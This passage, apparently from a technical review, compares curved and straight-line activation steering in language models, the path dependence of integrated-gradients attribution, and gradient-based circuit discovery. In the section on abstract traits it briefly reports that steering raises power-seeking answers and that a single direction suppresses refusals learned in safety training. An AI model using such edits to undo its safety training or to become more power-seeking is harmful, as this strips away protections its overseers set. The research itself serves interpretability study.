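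The results followed the pattern the researchers had predicted. With unedited vectors, verbs that favoured the "to" form pushed the model further towards that form, so a plot of the model's preference against verb bias sloped upwards. When the researchers flipped each bias from b to 1−b, the plot sloped downwards. When they set every verb's bias to the same extreme, the line became almost flat.

The flat line is harder to produce than the reversed slope. Suppose the model's preference rises by c for each unit of bias in the unedited vectors, and by c′ for each unit that the researchers add along the fitted direction. Flipping each verb's bias gives a slope of c − 2c′, which is negative when c′ is more than half of c. Setting all verbs to the same value gives a slope of c − c′, which is zero only if c′ equals c. The flat line therefore suggests that the edit controls the full difference between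 verbs, while a reversed slope could come from a direction that accounts for only part of it. But a direction that represents a general preference for one sentence form could produce both results, so they do not show that the direction stores facts about verbs in particular.

An orderly response to edits does not show that the model normally uses the variable that way. In ordinary priming, an unexpected pairing of verb and form has a stronger effect. Earlier work had found this in language models too, but the steering vectors did not reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues still found a graded "error signal" in the vectors, the mismatch between a verb's bias and the form it had appeared in. For verbs left out of the fitting, the predicted and true values of this signal had a rank correlation of up to 0.91. Editing the signal from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preference in the graded pattern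 they had predicted, although the effects of the unedited vectors showed no sign of depending on it.

The argument for judging by the whole curve is strongest for a variable like verb bias, whose intermediate values are part of the hypothesis. A researcher can predict what a bias of 0.3 should do and compare the edited vector with one from a verb that really has that bias. The researcher can't make this kind of comparison when the variable is a choice between singular and plural.

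## The case for steering along states the model naturally produces

Steering along a straight line may produce intermediate vectors that never occur on ordinary text. Bending the path can address this by keeping it close to natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues tried this with ordered concepts such as the days of the week and found that the outputs along the bent path also stay closer to natural outputs. They take this as evidence that the model's activations and its answers share an underlying arrangement of the days.

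### One curve through activations, another through outputs

The weekday experiment asks the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and steps of one to seven days give 49 questions, seven for each correct answer. The researchers saved the residual stream for every question at layer 28 and the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They kept only the 64 directions along which these activations varied most, and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. The Wednesday average, for example, covers "two days after Monday", "three days after Sunday" and five other questions.

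They then fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that passes exactly through all seven averages and closes into a loop. They call this curve the activation manifold (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface).

A second curve, the behaviour manifold, runs through the model's answers. For each question the researchers recorded the probability of each day, adding together spellings such as "Monday" and "monday", and put the probability of all other words into an eighth category. They averaged these distributions by correct answer and took the square root of every probability. In the resulting "Hellinger space", the distance between two distributions p and q is

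d(p, q) = (1/√2) √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The square roots give small probabilities more weight. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 moves its square root by 0.1, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the root by only 0.007. The model usually puts most of its probability on one day and a little on that day's neighbours, and in Hellinger space those small probabilities are enough to place the seven average outputs in a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The researchers fitted another spline through these seven points.

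### From Tuesday to Friday

The straight route is an ordinary partial patch from the Tuesday average to the Friday average. For the other route, let u₀ and u₁ be the positions of Tuesday and Friday along the spline, and let s be the function that turns a position into an activation. The spline route inserts

s((1−α)u₀ + αu₁)

so it blends the positions and stays on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each route, inserted each one into the model's run on 16 randomly chosen questions, and averaged the resulting outputs.

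On the spline route, probability moves steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday, then to Thursday and Friday. On the straight route, it jumps between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". In some of their examples, words unrelated to the task become more likely near the middle of the straight route than any answer of the right type.

The shape of the loop helps explain the jumps. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre. Its distances to the seven days would range from 0.81 to 1.22, so no day would be much closer than the others. Giving the network this vector would hardly make any one answer more likely than the rest, and the 49 questions might never produce a vector like it.

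### Measuring how far the outputs stray

To compare the routes in numbers, Wurgaft and colleagues measure how far each output is from the nearest point on the behaviour manifold. They define the energy of a route as the integral of this distance along it, and in practice they add up the distance at all 50 points:

E = Σₖ min over q of [ −log Σᵢ √(pₖᵢ qᵢ) ]

Here pₖ is the output distribution at point k, and q ranges over the curve. The expression in brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

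Suppose, as an idealised case, that the model is always certain on ordinary questions. The output curve between Tuesday and Wednesday then consists roughly of blends of those two days. An even blend of Tuesday and Friday is off the curve, and the nearest outputs on it are pure Tuesday and pure Friday, each at a distance of −log √0.5, or about 0.35. We can therefore interpret an energy by dividing it by 0.35, which gives the number of the 50 points that would have to be blends this bad if all the others were exactly on the curve.

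| Task | Energy, spline route | Energy, straight route | Bad blends out of 50, spline | Bad blends out of 50, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1 | 3 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1 | 3 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 7 | 20 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 15 | 39 |

The spline route has lower energy than the straight route in all four tasks, by an average factor of 2.8. But the absolute difference is small for weekdays and months, where even the straight route's outputs are mostly close to natural ones. A third of the weekday routes join neighbouring days, where the two routes cannot differ much. For ages, which run from 10 to 100, the energy is high on both routes.

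Energy also doesn't depend on the order of the outputs. A route that gave pure Tuesday at 25 points and then pure Friday at the next 25 would have an energy of 0, even though it skips Wednesday and Thursday. The ordered transitions and the low energy are therefore separate findings.

### How much of the result the method guarantees

The researchers fitted the spline from Tuesday to Friday so that it passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday. Each average is taken over activations that normally lead the model to answer with that day, so inserting it will probably produce the same answer. If the curve passes through the averages in calendar order, the model will then output the days in that order.

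The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they took it from the activations, using the angle of each day's or month's average activation in the two directions of greatest variation. These angles follow the calendar, which is a fact about the model, but it was visible before any intervention. The researchers also had to know that the days form a cycle before they could close the curve.

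The same concern applies to another of their results. They found that distances along the two curves agree closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations agree less well with distances along the output curve, with correlations of 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 respectively. But the distance along a curve from C to F is the sum of three steps, and if the steps have similar lengths, the distance is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Any two curves that pass through the same items in the same order with fairly even spacing will show a high correlation, so the figures for letters and ages are weak evidence of a shared shape.

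*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an article by Goodfire, the AI research company involved in the study, calls the match striking because the two geometries "need not align at all". This argument is stronger between the averages than at the averages themselves. Halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, the model could have answered "Sunday" or a word that is not a day. The low energy of the weekday route suggests that the model usually divides its probability between neighbouring days instead, which the spline fitting does not guarantee.

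However, the researchers also interpolated the output curve between its averages, so "natural" partly means "close to their interpolation". Low energy also does not mean that the change from one day to the next is gradual. In the idealised case, every blend of Wednesday and Thursday lies on the curve, so a sudden switch between them adds no energy. Gupta and colleagues saw uneven changes when they moved an activation around a similar ring at layer 2, and smoother ones at layer 28. Layer 28 is close to the output, so little computation remains that could make the ring and the output curve differ in shape.

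### Working backwards from the outputs

The reverse test starts from the behaviour manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They let the search change 32 of the 64 directions and defined the path as a smooth curve through 10 adjustable points. The search started from the straight line and reduced the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, without using the activation spline.

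They then measured how closely the optimised path followed the spline:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the spline route) / (sum of squared distances to the path's own mean)

A path that lies exactly on the spline route scores 1.

| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The target outputs already pass through the days in order, so the path's order is again expected. Its position is more informative. A weekday output has only seven probabilities that can vary freely, while the search can adjust 32 numbers at each point, so many different activations could produce the same output, including some nothing like natural ones. The search nevertheless moved from the straight line towards the curve through natural activations.

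The weekday result is the cleanest of the four because the other three tasks needed an added penalty. The researchers used it to keep the activation's length close to that of the two endpoints, since the search might otherwise drift into a "high-norm shortcut". This suggests that unnaturally long activations can also produce the target outputs. The score is also a loose measure. It counts only the directions in which the spline route varies, and it compares each point with the nearest part of the route, even if that part belongs to a different day.

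The path and the spline agree much less for ages than for the other concepts. For ages, the squared distances to the spline are still about half as large as the path's own spread, possibly because the search has to match probabilities for 91 ages with 32 numbers per point, and a close match may not exist.

### Grids and a moving car

The researchers repeated the steering comparison on two-dimensional concepts. They placed unrelated nouns on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word neighboured the one before. The model can learn from such a prompt which words are neighbours. They then fitted a curved sheet through the average activation for each grid position. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predictions up or down within a column, and moving along the other shifted them sideways. Straight routes again made the predictions jump, both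 on this grid and on a 9 × 9 cylinder.

The researchers supplied the grid coordinates for the fit, so the order has the same weakness here as it does for letters. But these neighbours exist only in the prompt, so the result shows that activations can match outputs without an arrangement the model learned in training.

Their last task uses a small network that predicts the next frame of a video in which a car drives out of a valley. Steering along a curve fitted to natural activations produces predicted images of the car moving smoothly uphill, whereas steering along the straight line makes the car blur and then jump to its destination. These images are good evidence because the network generates them from the altered activations. The correlation of 0.996 between distances along the activation and output curves is weaker evidence. The researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions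 from the activations themselves, by measuring how close each one is to the typical activation for each position, so some agreement was inevitable.

### Putting both routes in the same 64 directions

Another complication in the language-model comparison is that the two routes replace different amounts of the activation. On the spline route, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 selected directions and kept the rest of the original question's activation. On the straight route, they replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages. The straight route therefore removed more information about the question at every point, including both ends, which could account for some of its extra energy.

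Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran both routes within the same 64 directions. They used the same four tasks, the same layer and an instruction-tuned version of the model. They also tested a method of their own that requires no averages labelled by answer and no order. It trains a small network to map activations so that the distance between two of them matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs they lead to. A small step Δ from an activation h then has the length

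‖J(h)Δ‖

where J(h) describes how the small network's map responds to small changes at h. Steps that barely affect the model's answer count as short. (The method adds a small cost for every step, so that none is free.) The steering route is the shortest path by this measure. Riemannian geometry is the mathematics of such distances, in which the length of a step depends on where it starts.

| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned route | In-between answers reached, spline | In-between answers reached, learned route |
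|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

These energies are on a smaller scale than those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so they can be compared only with each other. The spline's advantage over the straight line has almost disappeared. The spline has slightly lower energy for letters and slightly higher energy for months and ages.

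Both routes had little effect on the model in these runs, which left little room for the choice of route to matter, so this may not be a real failure to replicate. On weekdays, the most likely next word was a day at only 4% to 5% of the points, and the final point gave the target day as the top answer for 29% of pairs. Months and ages are more informative because both routes always ended with the target as the top answer, though with only 13% or 14% of the probability. The spline still had no advantage there. We don't know why the same kind of edit steered the model well in one study and poorly in the other. Until someone runs both routes in the same directions with edits that work, we can't say how much of the original difference comes from the shape of the path.

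The learned route steers more strongly than the other two. When the concept is age, it ends with 78% of the probability on the target, compared with 14% for the others. But it replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation, and Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of its advantage. Of the three routes, it has the lowest energy for weekdays and months but the highest for letters and ages, so a route based on the model's outputs does not always produce more natural outputs along the way.

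The months row also shows that a path can have lower energy but do worse on order. The learned route has less than half the spline's energy, yet it reaches only half of the months in between, while the spline reaches 82%. A researcher asking whether the model passes through March and April on the way to May would get a different answer from each measure.

### When the halfway state also occurs naturally

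No ordinary question in the weekday task has an answer halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, so there is nothing to compare the model's output with when it is steered halfway. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a variable that has natural intermediate values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and looked at its probabilities for the next number. After about 100 numbers, those probabilities closely match the distribution that generated the list.

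Researchers collected activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The activations form a curve as the mean changes. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500. For the straight path, they used difference-of-means steering with a strength of 0.5, based on the average activations for 300 and 700.

When the outputs along this line reach a mean of 500, they are spread much more widely than the original distribution, even though the intervention is meant to change only the mean. Moving the activation instead along a spline through the averages shifts the mean but keeps the spread close to 100.

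Here "natural" has a clear meaning, because lists with a mean of 500 exist and the model's response to them is known. But most of the evidence is plots, and the averages that define the curve include the one for 500. A stricter test would leave out that average, fit the curve to the rest, and check whether the interpolated activation still gives the right spread.

The study also shows that natural states need not all lie on one curve. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. Straight-line steering also produces widely spread outputs. The activations may differ between the two cases, but a wide spread alone does not make an output unnatural. A curve fitted only to consistent lists will miss the states the model enters when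 the evidence conflicts.

### Refusal, humour and other abstract traits

Wurgaft and colleagues say their tasks are simple in several ways. The answer is the concept itself, so the concept's arrangement is directly visible in the outputs. They look only at the next token, while a trait such as flattery shows up over a whole response. They also had to know how the values of each concept relate to each other. And they steer the final answer rather than a variable the model computes on the way to it, such as an object's shape when the task is to predict its weight. This last limit matters for explanations of mechanisms, which are often about such variables. They name refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as traits that still need testing.

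*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a curved steering method to eight behaviours and traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The method maps each activation into a space that also represents products of its entries, adds a fixed direction there and maps the result back. A straight step in that space becomes a curved step among the original activations, and the size and direction of the curved step depend on the starting point.

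They measured the behaviours by how much steering raised the probability of a matching multiple-choice answer. For the traits, a language model scored written responses from 0 to 100. The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In the Llama model, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it raised the rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86. In the Phi model, the rudeness result was reversed, at 100 for the curved method and 61 for the straight one.

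These scores measure how far each method moved the behaviour, not whether the states along the way were natural. A method could score highest by pushing the model into an unusual state in which it always chooses the power-seeking answer. The results for rudeness and humour count against the idea that curved steering is better in general. Raval and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how curved the activations for a trait are. On artificial data whose curvature they controlled, the two methods performed similarly at low curvature, but straight steering strayed much further from the data at high curvature.

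Results on refusal are also mixed. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single straight direction is enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions did not reliably control refusal in more general contexts. This suggests a more complicated arrangement, though not necessarily a curved one. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, add that the model may not use a direction to produce a trait even if steering along it changes that trait, and staying close to natural activations does not rule this problem out.

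To test the case for natural paths on a trait like refusal, researchers would need ordinary prompts that produce refusal to known, intermediate degrees. They could then compare a half-strength intervention with a natural case of partial refusal, as Sarfati and colleagues could compare a steered mean of 500 with a real one. Without such prompts, a curve between "refuses" and "complies" interpolates between two groups of activations, and smoothly changing outputs along it would not show that the model represents anything in between.

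## The case that the result depends on the route chosen

Two routes between the same pair of activations can produce different outputs along the way, as the spline and the straight line from Tuesday to Friday did. A sceptic concludes that what happens along a path reflects the experimenter's choice of route as much as it reflects the network. We can make this objection exact with path attribution, which reduces a whole path to one number per input. For simple functions, we can calculate how those numbers change with the route.

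### From one gradient to a path of gradients

An attribution method divides a change in a network's output among the parts of the input that changed. It compares the input we want to explain with a baseline input, which for an image is often all black. The method that needs the least compute takes the gradient at the input, which is the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input, and multiplies each slope by how far that part moved from the baseline.

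Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can miss a cause. Their example is a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, and x is the only possible cause. But the function has saturated by x = 2, so its slope there is zero and the gradient attributes none of this increase to x.

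The remedy is to add up gradients along the way. Let γ(α) be a route that starts at the baseline x′ when α = 0 and reaches the input x when α = 1. The credit for input i is the path integral

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(α)) · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to input i at that point, and the second is how fast the route is changing that input. Integrated gradients uses the straight route, where the second factor is constant:

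IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output.

This agreement follows from the chain rule. The terms for all the inputs add up to the rate at which the output changes along the route, and integrating that rate gives F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for every smooth route between the two points, so the total credit depends only on the endpoints.

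### The same total, divided differently

The path does affect how the total divides among the inputs. For example, when f = x₁x₂ and the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁.

On the straight route, both inputs equal α, so each gets a credit of ∫α dα = ½. If x₁ moves first instead, x₂ is still 0 while x₁ rises, so the slope in x₁ is 0 and x₁ gets no credit. When x₂ rises, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets credit for the whole change.

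| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Output at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ | 0.25 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ up to 2, x₁ up to 1, x₂ back to 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If we draw the route as a curve with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the credit for x₁ is the area under the curve. Routes that only raise the inputs can give x₁ any share between 0 and 1. A route that overshoots, like the last one in the table, can give one input more than the whole change and the other a negative share.

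The dose–response curve also depends on the route. Along the straight line the output is α², which rises smoothly. If x₁ moves during the first half and x₂ during the second, the output stays at 0 until α = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. An experimenter might report a threshold at 0.5, although that is only the point where x₂ starts to move. Path credits are less arbitrary than the curve in one respect, because changing the speed of movement along a route changes the curve but not the credits.

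The route makes no difference when the inputs don't interact. If F = g(x₁) + h(x₂), for example, the slope with respect to x₁ doesn't depend on x₂. For any smooth function of two inputs, Green's theorem shows that the credits for x₁ on two routes that don't cross differ by the integral of ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between them. This second derivative measures how much x₂ changes the effect of x₁, so if two routes give different credits, the inputs must interact. Equal credits are weaker evidence that the inputs don't interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

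### Which axioms pick out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms, conditions that any reasonable division of credit should meet. The idea comes from economics, where the Aumann–Shapley method divides the cost of a joint project among users with different demands. Besides completeness, the axioms include linearity, which requires the credits for a weighted sum of two networks to equal the same weighted sum of each network's credits. The dummy axiom gives no credit to an input that never affects the output, and implementation invariance requires identical credits for any two networks that compute the same function.

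Every path method satisfies these four axioms, so we need a further condition, symmetry, to choose a route. Symmetry requires that two inputs get equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same starting value and the same final value. For x₁x₂, this rules out moving x₁ first.

Symmetry alone does not single out the straight-line path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original proof. A method could follow the straight line whenever two inputs share their start and end values, but take a curved path between other endpoints, such as (0, 0) and (1, 3). They add affine scale invariance, which requires that changing an input's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change its credit. If every input changes between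 the endpoints, a change of units can turn those endpoints into (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method has to use rescaled copies of a single path. Symmetry then forces that path onto the diagonal.

This proof still assumes that a method uses one route and never reverses an input along it. The Shapley value, an alternative from the same branch of economics, switches the inputs from their old values to their new ones one at a time and averages over every possible order. It also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance, but it often gives different answers.

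| Function | From zero to | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (1, 3) | 16 and 48 | 19 and 45 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | (1, 1) | 100/101 and 1/101 | ½ and ½ |

In the second row, x₁ is the smaller input at every point on the straight line, so it gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also object to the amount of computation the Shapley value requires, since n inputs can switch in n! orders, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Needing less computation is a good reason to use a method, but it isn't evidence that the method's division of credit describes the network better.

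Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that integrated gradients is unique without assuming a single route, but they use other axioms. One of these, proportionality, requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input gets credit in proportion to its amount. If two investors put in 1 and 3 and the return depends only on their total, they should share it 1 to 3, as in the third row. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They doubt that any one attribution method is best, and read the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable.

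Implementation invariance may be the most doubtful axiom for someone studying mechanisms. The earlier toy networks A and C compute the same function, so any method that satisfies this axiom must give their input the same credit. Even if we apply path attribution to C's internal units instead, each unit gets credit only for its net change between the endpoints, because C adds the two together. That credit is 1 for z² and 0 for z(1−z). The downstream states show that the second unit is active between the endpoints, but its zero credit hides this, even though the method uses every point on the path.

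### Where the route starts

The baseline matters as much as the route. Integrated gradients gives zero credit to any input that equals its baseline value, however the network uses that input, so black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows this with a photograph of a Doberman, where integrated gradients overlooks the black parts of the dog and credits the white background.

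A common answer is to choose a neutral baseline. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input lies on the decision boundary, where a classifier favours no class. They search the boundary for the best baseline for each input, and test the method on synthetic data. They need a second criterion because many inputs can be neutral. For example, x₁x₂ is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). For the input (1, 1), integrated gradients attributes ½ each to x₁ and x₂ with the first baseline, but ¼ and ¾ with the second.

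A distant baseline can also make attributions reflect network behaviour that doesn't apply at the input. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) gives an example, simplified here. A network outputs x₁ + 4x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 4x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is four times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But two thirds of the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) lies in the first region, so x₁ gets an attribution of 3 and x₂ gets 4.5. At (4, 4), where the output is also 4x₁ + x₂, they get 13 and 7.

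Akhtar and Jalwana avoid this by choosing a baseline in the same region as the input, so the credits follow the formula that applies there. The original credits correctly describe how the output rose from 0 to 7.5, but not what the output responds to now, so whether they were wrong depends on the question. A researcher who uses patching usually wants to know how the output changed, since a corrupted prompt is meant to make the network behave differently.

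### Routes that follow the model

The straight line between two images passes through faded mixtures that the network may never have seen, and the line between two activations has a similar problem. Some methods therefore use a path that isn't straight. One gradually sharpens a blurred image, and another changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

Zhuo and Ge use the network to determine both the route and the baseline. They choose a reference image from another class, then adjust the input in small steps so that its activations in the second-to-last layer move closer to those of the reference. The images produced along the way form the route, and the last one is the baseline. They do this because of saturation: much of the straight line can pass through regions where the output hardly changes, and small, irrelevant gradients add up there as noise.

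They report better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits, written questions and maps of defects on silicon wafers. But a pixel gets a large credit only if the output is sensitive to it and the search moved it a lot, so the search has already limited which pixels can score highly. Because the route depends on a hidden layer, two networks that compute the same function can also receive different credits. This violates implementation invariance, though someone studying mechanisms might welcome the difference. Tests of accuracy don't fully settle the matter either. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated the effects of a bad attribution method from those of a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image.

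Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over many baselines along it. A gradient at position α counts only for the baselines that come before it. If these are evenly spread, averaging over them amounts to weighting each gradient by α:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ α · ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

If the gradients contain noise that is independent from point to point, the weighting cuts the variance of the credits to one third. But it also shrinks the credits. When the gradient is constant along the line, the credit halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise increases relative to the credit. For x₁x₂, where the gradients grow towards the input, the credits fall only from ½ to ⅓, so the noise decreases relative to the credits.

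The method also lacks ordinary completeness. The credits add up to the final output minus the average output along the line, so even the total depends on the route. For x₁x₂, the total is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. In the saturating example, the credit for x drops from 1 to ¼ because the early part of the line, where the output rises, gets the least weight.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They organise it around five choices, including the reference point, the path and what it means for an input to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differed in more than their paths, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the path. Readers could learn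 from the checklist which path a study used, but someone would still have to run another path to find out whether it changes the ranking.

### One gradient or several inside a language model

The same problem arises with internal activations. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 of these connections, or edges, and an exact search patches them one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score for an edge from component u to a later component v as

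(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The loss is a readout with its sign reversed. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

This single gradient can miss a cause, as it did in the ReLU example. In an extreme case, the loss measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one. On the clean prompt that distance is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

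Hanna and colleagues therefore replace the single gradient with an average over m blends of the two prompts, a method known as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

The vectors e and e′ represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. The model can process a blend of the two prompts' token vectors, even though there is no text halfway between the prompts.

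The formula departs slightly from a true path integral, because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u instead of following u's changes step by step. The scores therefore need not add up to the total effect. Hanna and colleagues also use only five steps and take the gradient at the end of each one. For x₁x₂, this would credit each input with 0.6, making a total of 1.2 instead of 1. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each step, which requires no extra computation and credits each input with exactly 0.5.

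The corrupted prompt is the baseline. It is real text, so it avoids the trouble with black images, but it still affects the result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt contains a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses Mary over a random name. Other methods start the path at zero. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to find components that affect whether a long chain of reasoning ends in the right answer. A zero activation raises the same question as a black pixel, since the network may never produce it.

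### How much the route changes the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges at their clean values and corrupt all the others. In their original tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from a single gradient, and better on many tasks. Mueller and colleagues measure how well a circuit preserves behaviour with the same normalized logit difference used for a single patch. A circuit scores 0 if it behaves like the fully corrupted model and 1 if it behaves like the full model. They compute this score for circuits of many sizes. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit–model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best.

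*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a competition based on this benchmark, measured on hidden test data for eleven combinations of model and task. The first two columns of scores below are averages over all eleven. The last column comes from a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the chance that a true circuit edge ranks above an edge outside the circuit.

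| Where the method takes gradients | CPR | CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt only | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Blends of the two prompts | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Blends of activations, layer by layer | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

(The CPR and CMD scores must come from differently selected circuits, because a CPR of 1.56 would by itself imply a CMD of at least 0.56.)

Averaging gradients over blended prompts raised CPR in all eleven cases. On the Mary and John task with Qwen-2.5, CPR rose from 0.26 to 1.63. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which they can do by leaving out components that work against that answer. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, blended prompts did better than the single gradient in four cases, equally well in four and worse in three. Blending therefore clearly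 helps to find edges that are useful for the task, but the evidence that the resulting circuits describe the model more accurately is much weaker.

The two integrated versions take different routes, and this sometimes changes their scores a great deal. On the Mary and John task, their CMD scores are within 0.01 of each other for all four models. On easy school science questions with Llama-3.1, blending prompts does better, scoring 0.11 against 0.30 for blending activations. The ranking reverses in the test on a known circuit, where blending activations does best and blending prompts does slightly worse than a single gradient. That test covers only one small model, but it is the only one where the correct answer is known.

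The route that best approximates an exact patch does not necessarily give the best circuit. On the Mary and John task with Qwen-2.5, exact patching of each edge did worse than blending prompts, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, and that edges patched separately can behave differently when patched together.

One team in the competition averaged each edge's scores from all three gradient methods instead of choosing one. On the Mary and John task, this raised CPR to 2.11 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, from 1.85 and 1.63 with blended prompts alone. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, the average did worse, at 0.79 compared with 1.16.

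## Whether a full patch measures one component or its interactions

When a researcher patches one component, the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted prompt in denoising. For the function x₁x₂, the credit for x₁ was 0 when it moved first and 1 when it moved last. A component's patching score can likewise depend on whether the rest of the network has already moved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out exactly how the noising and denoising scores differ, and find that in real language models the two can give very different sets of important components.

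### Two effects for one component

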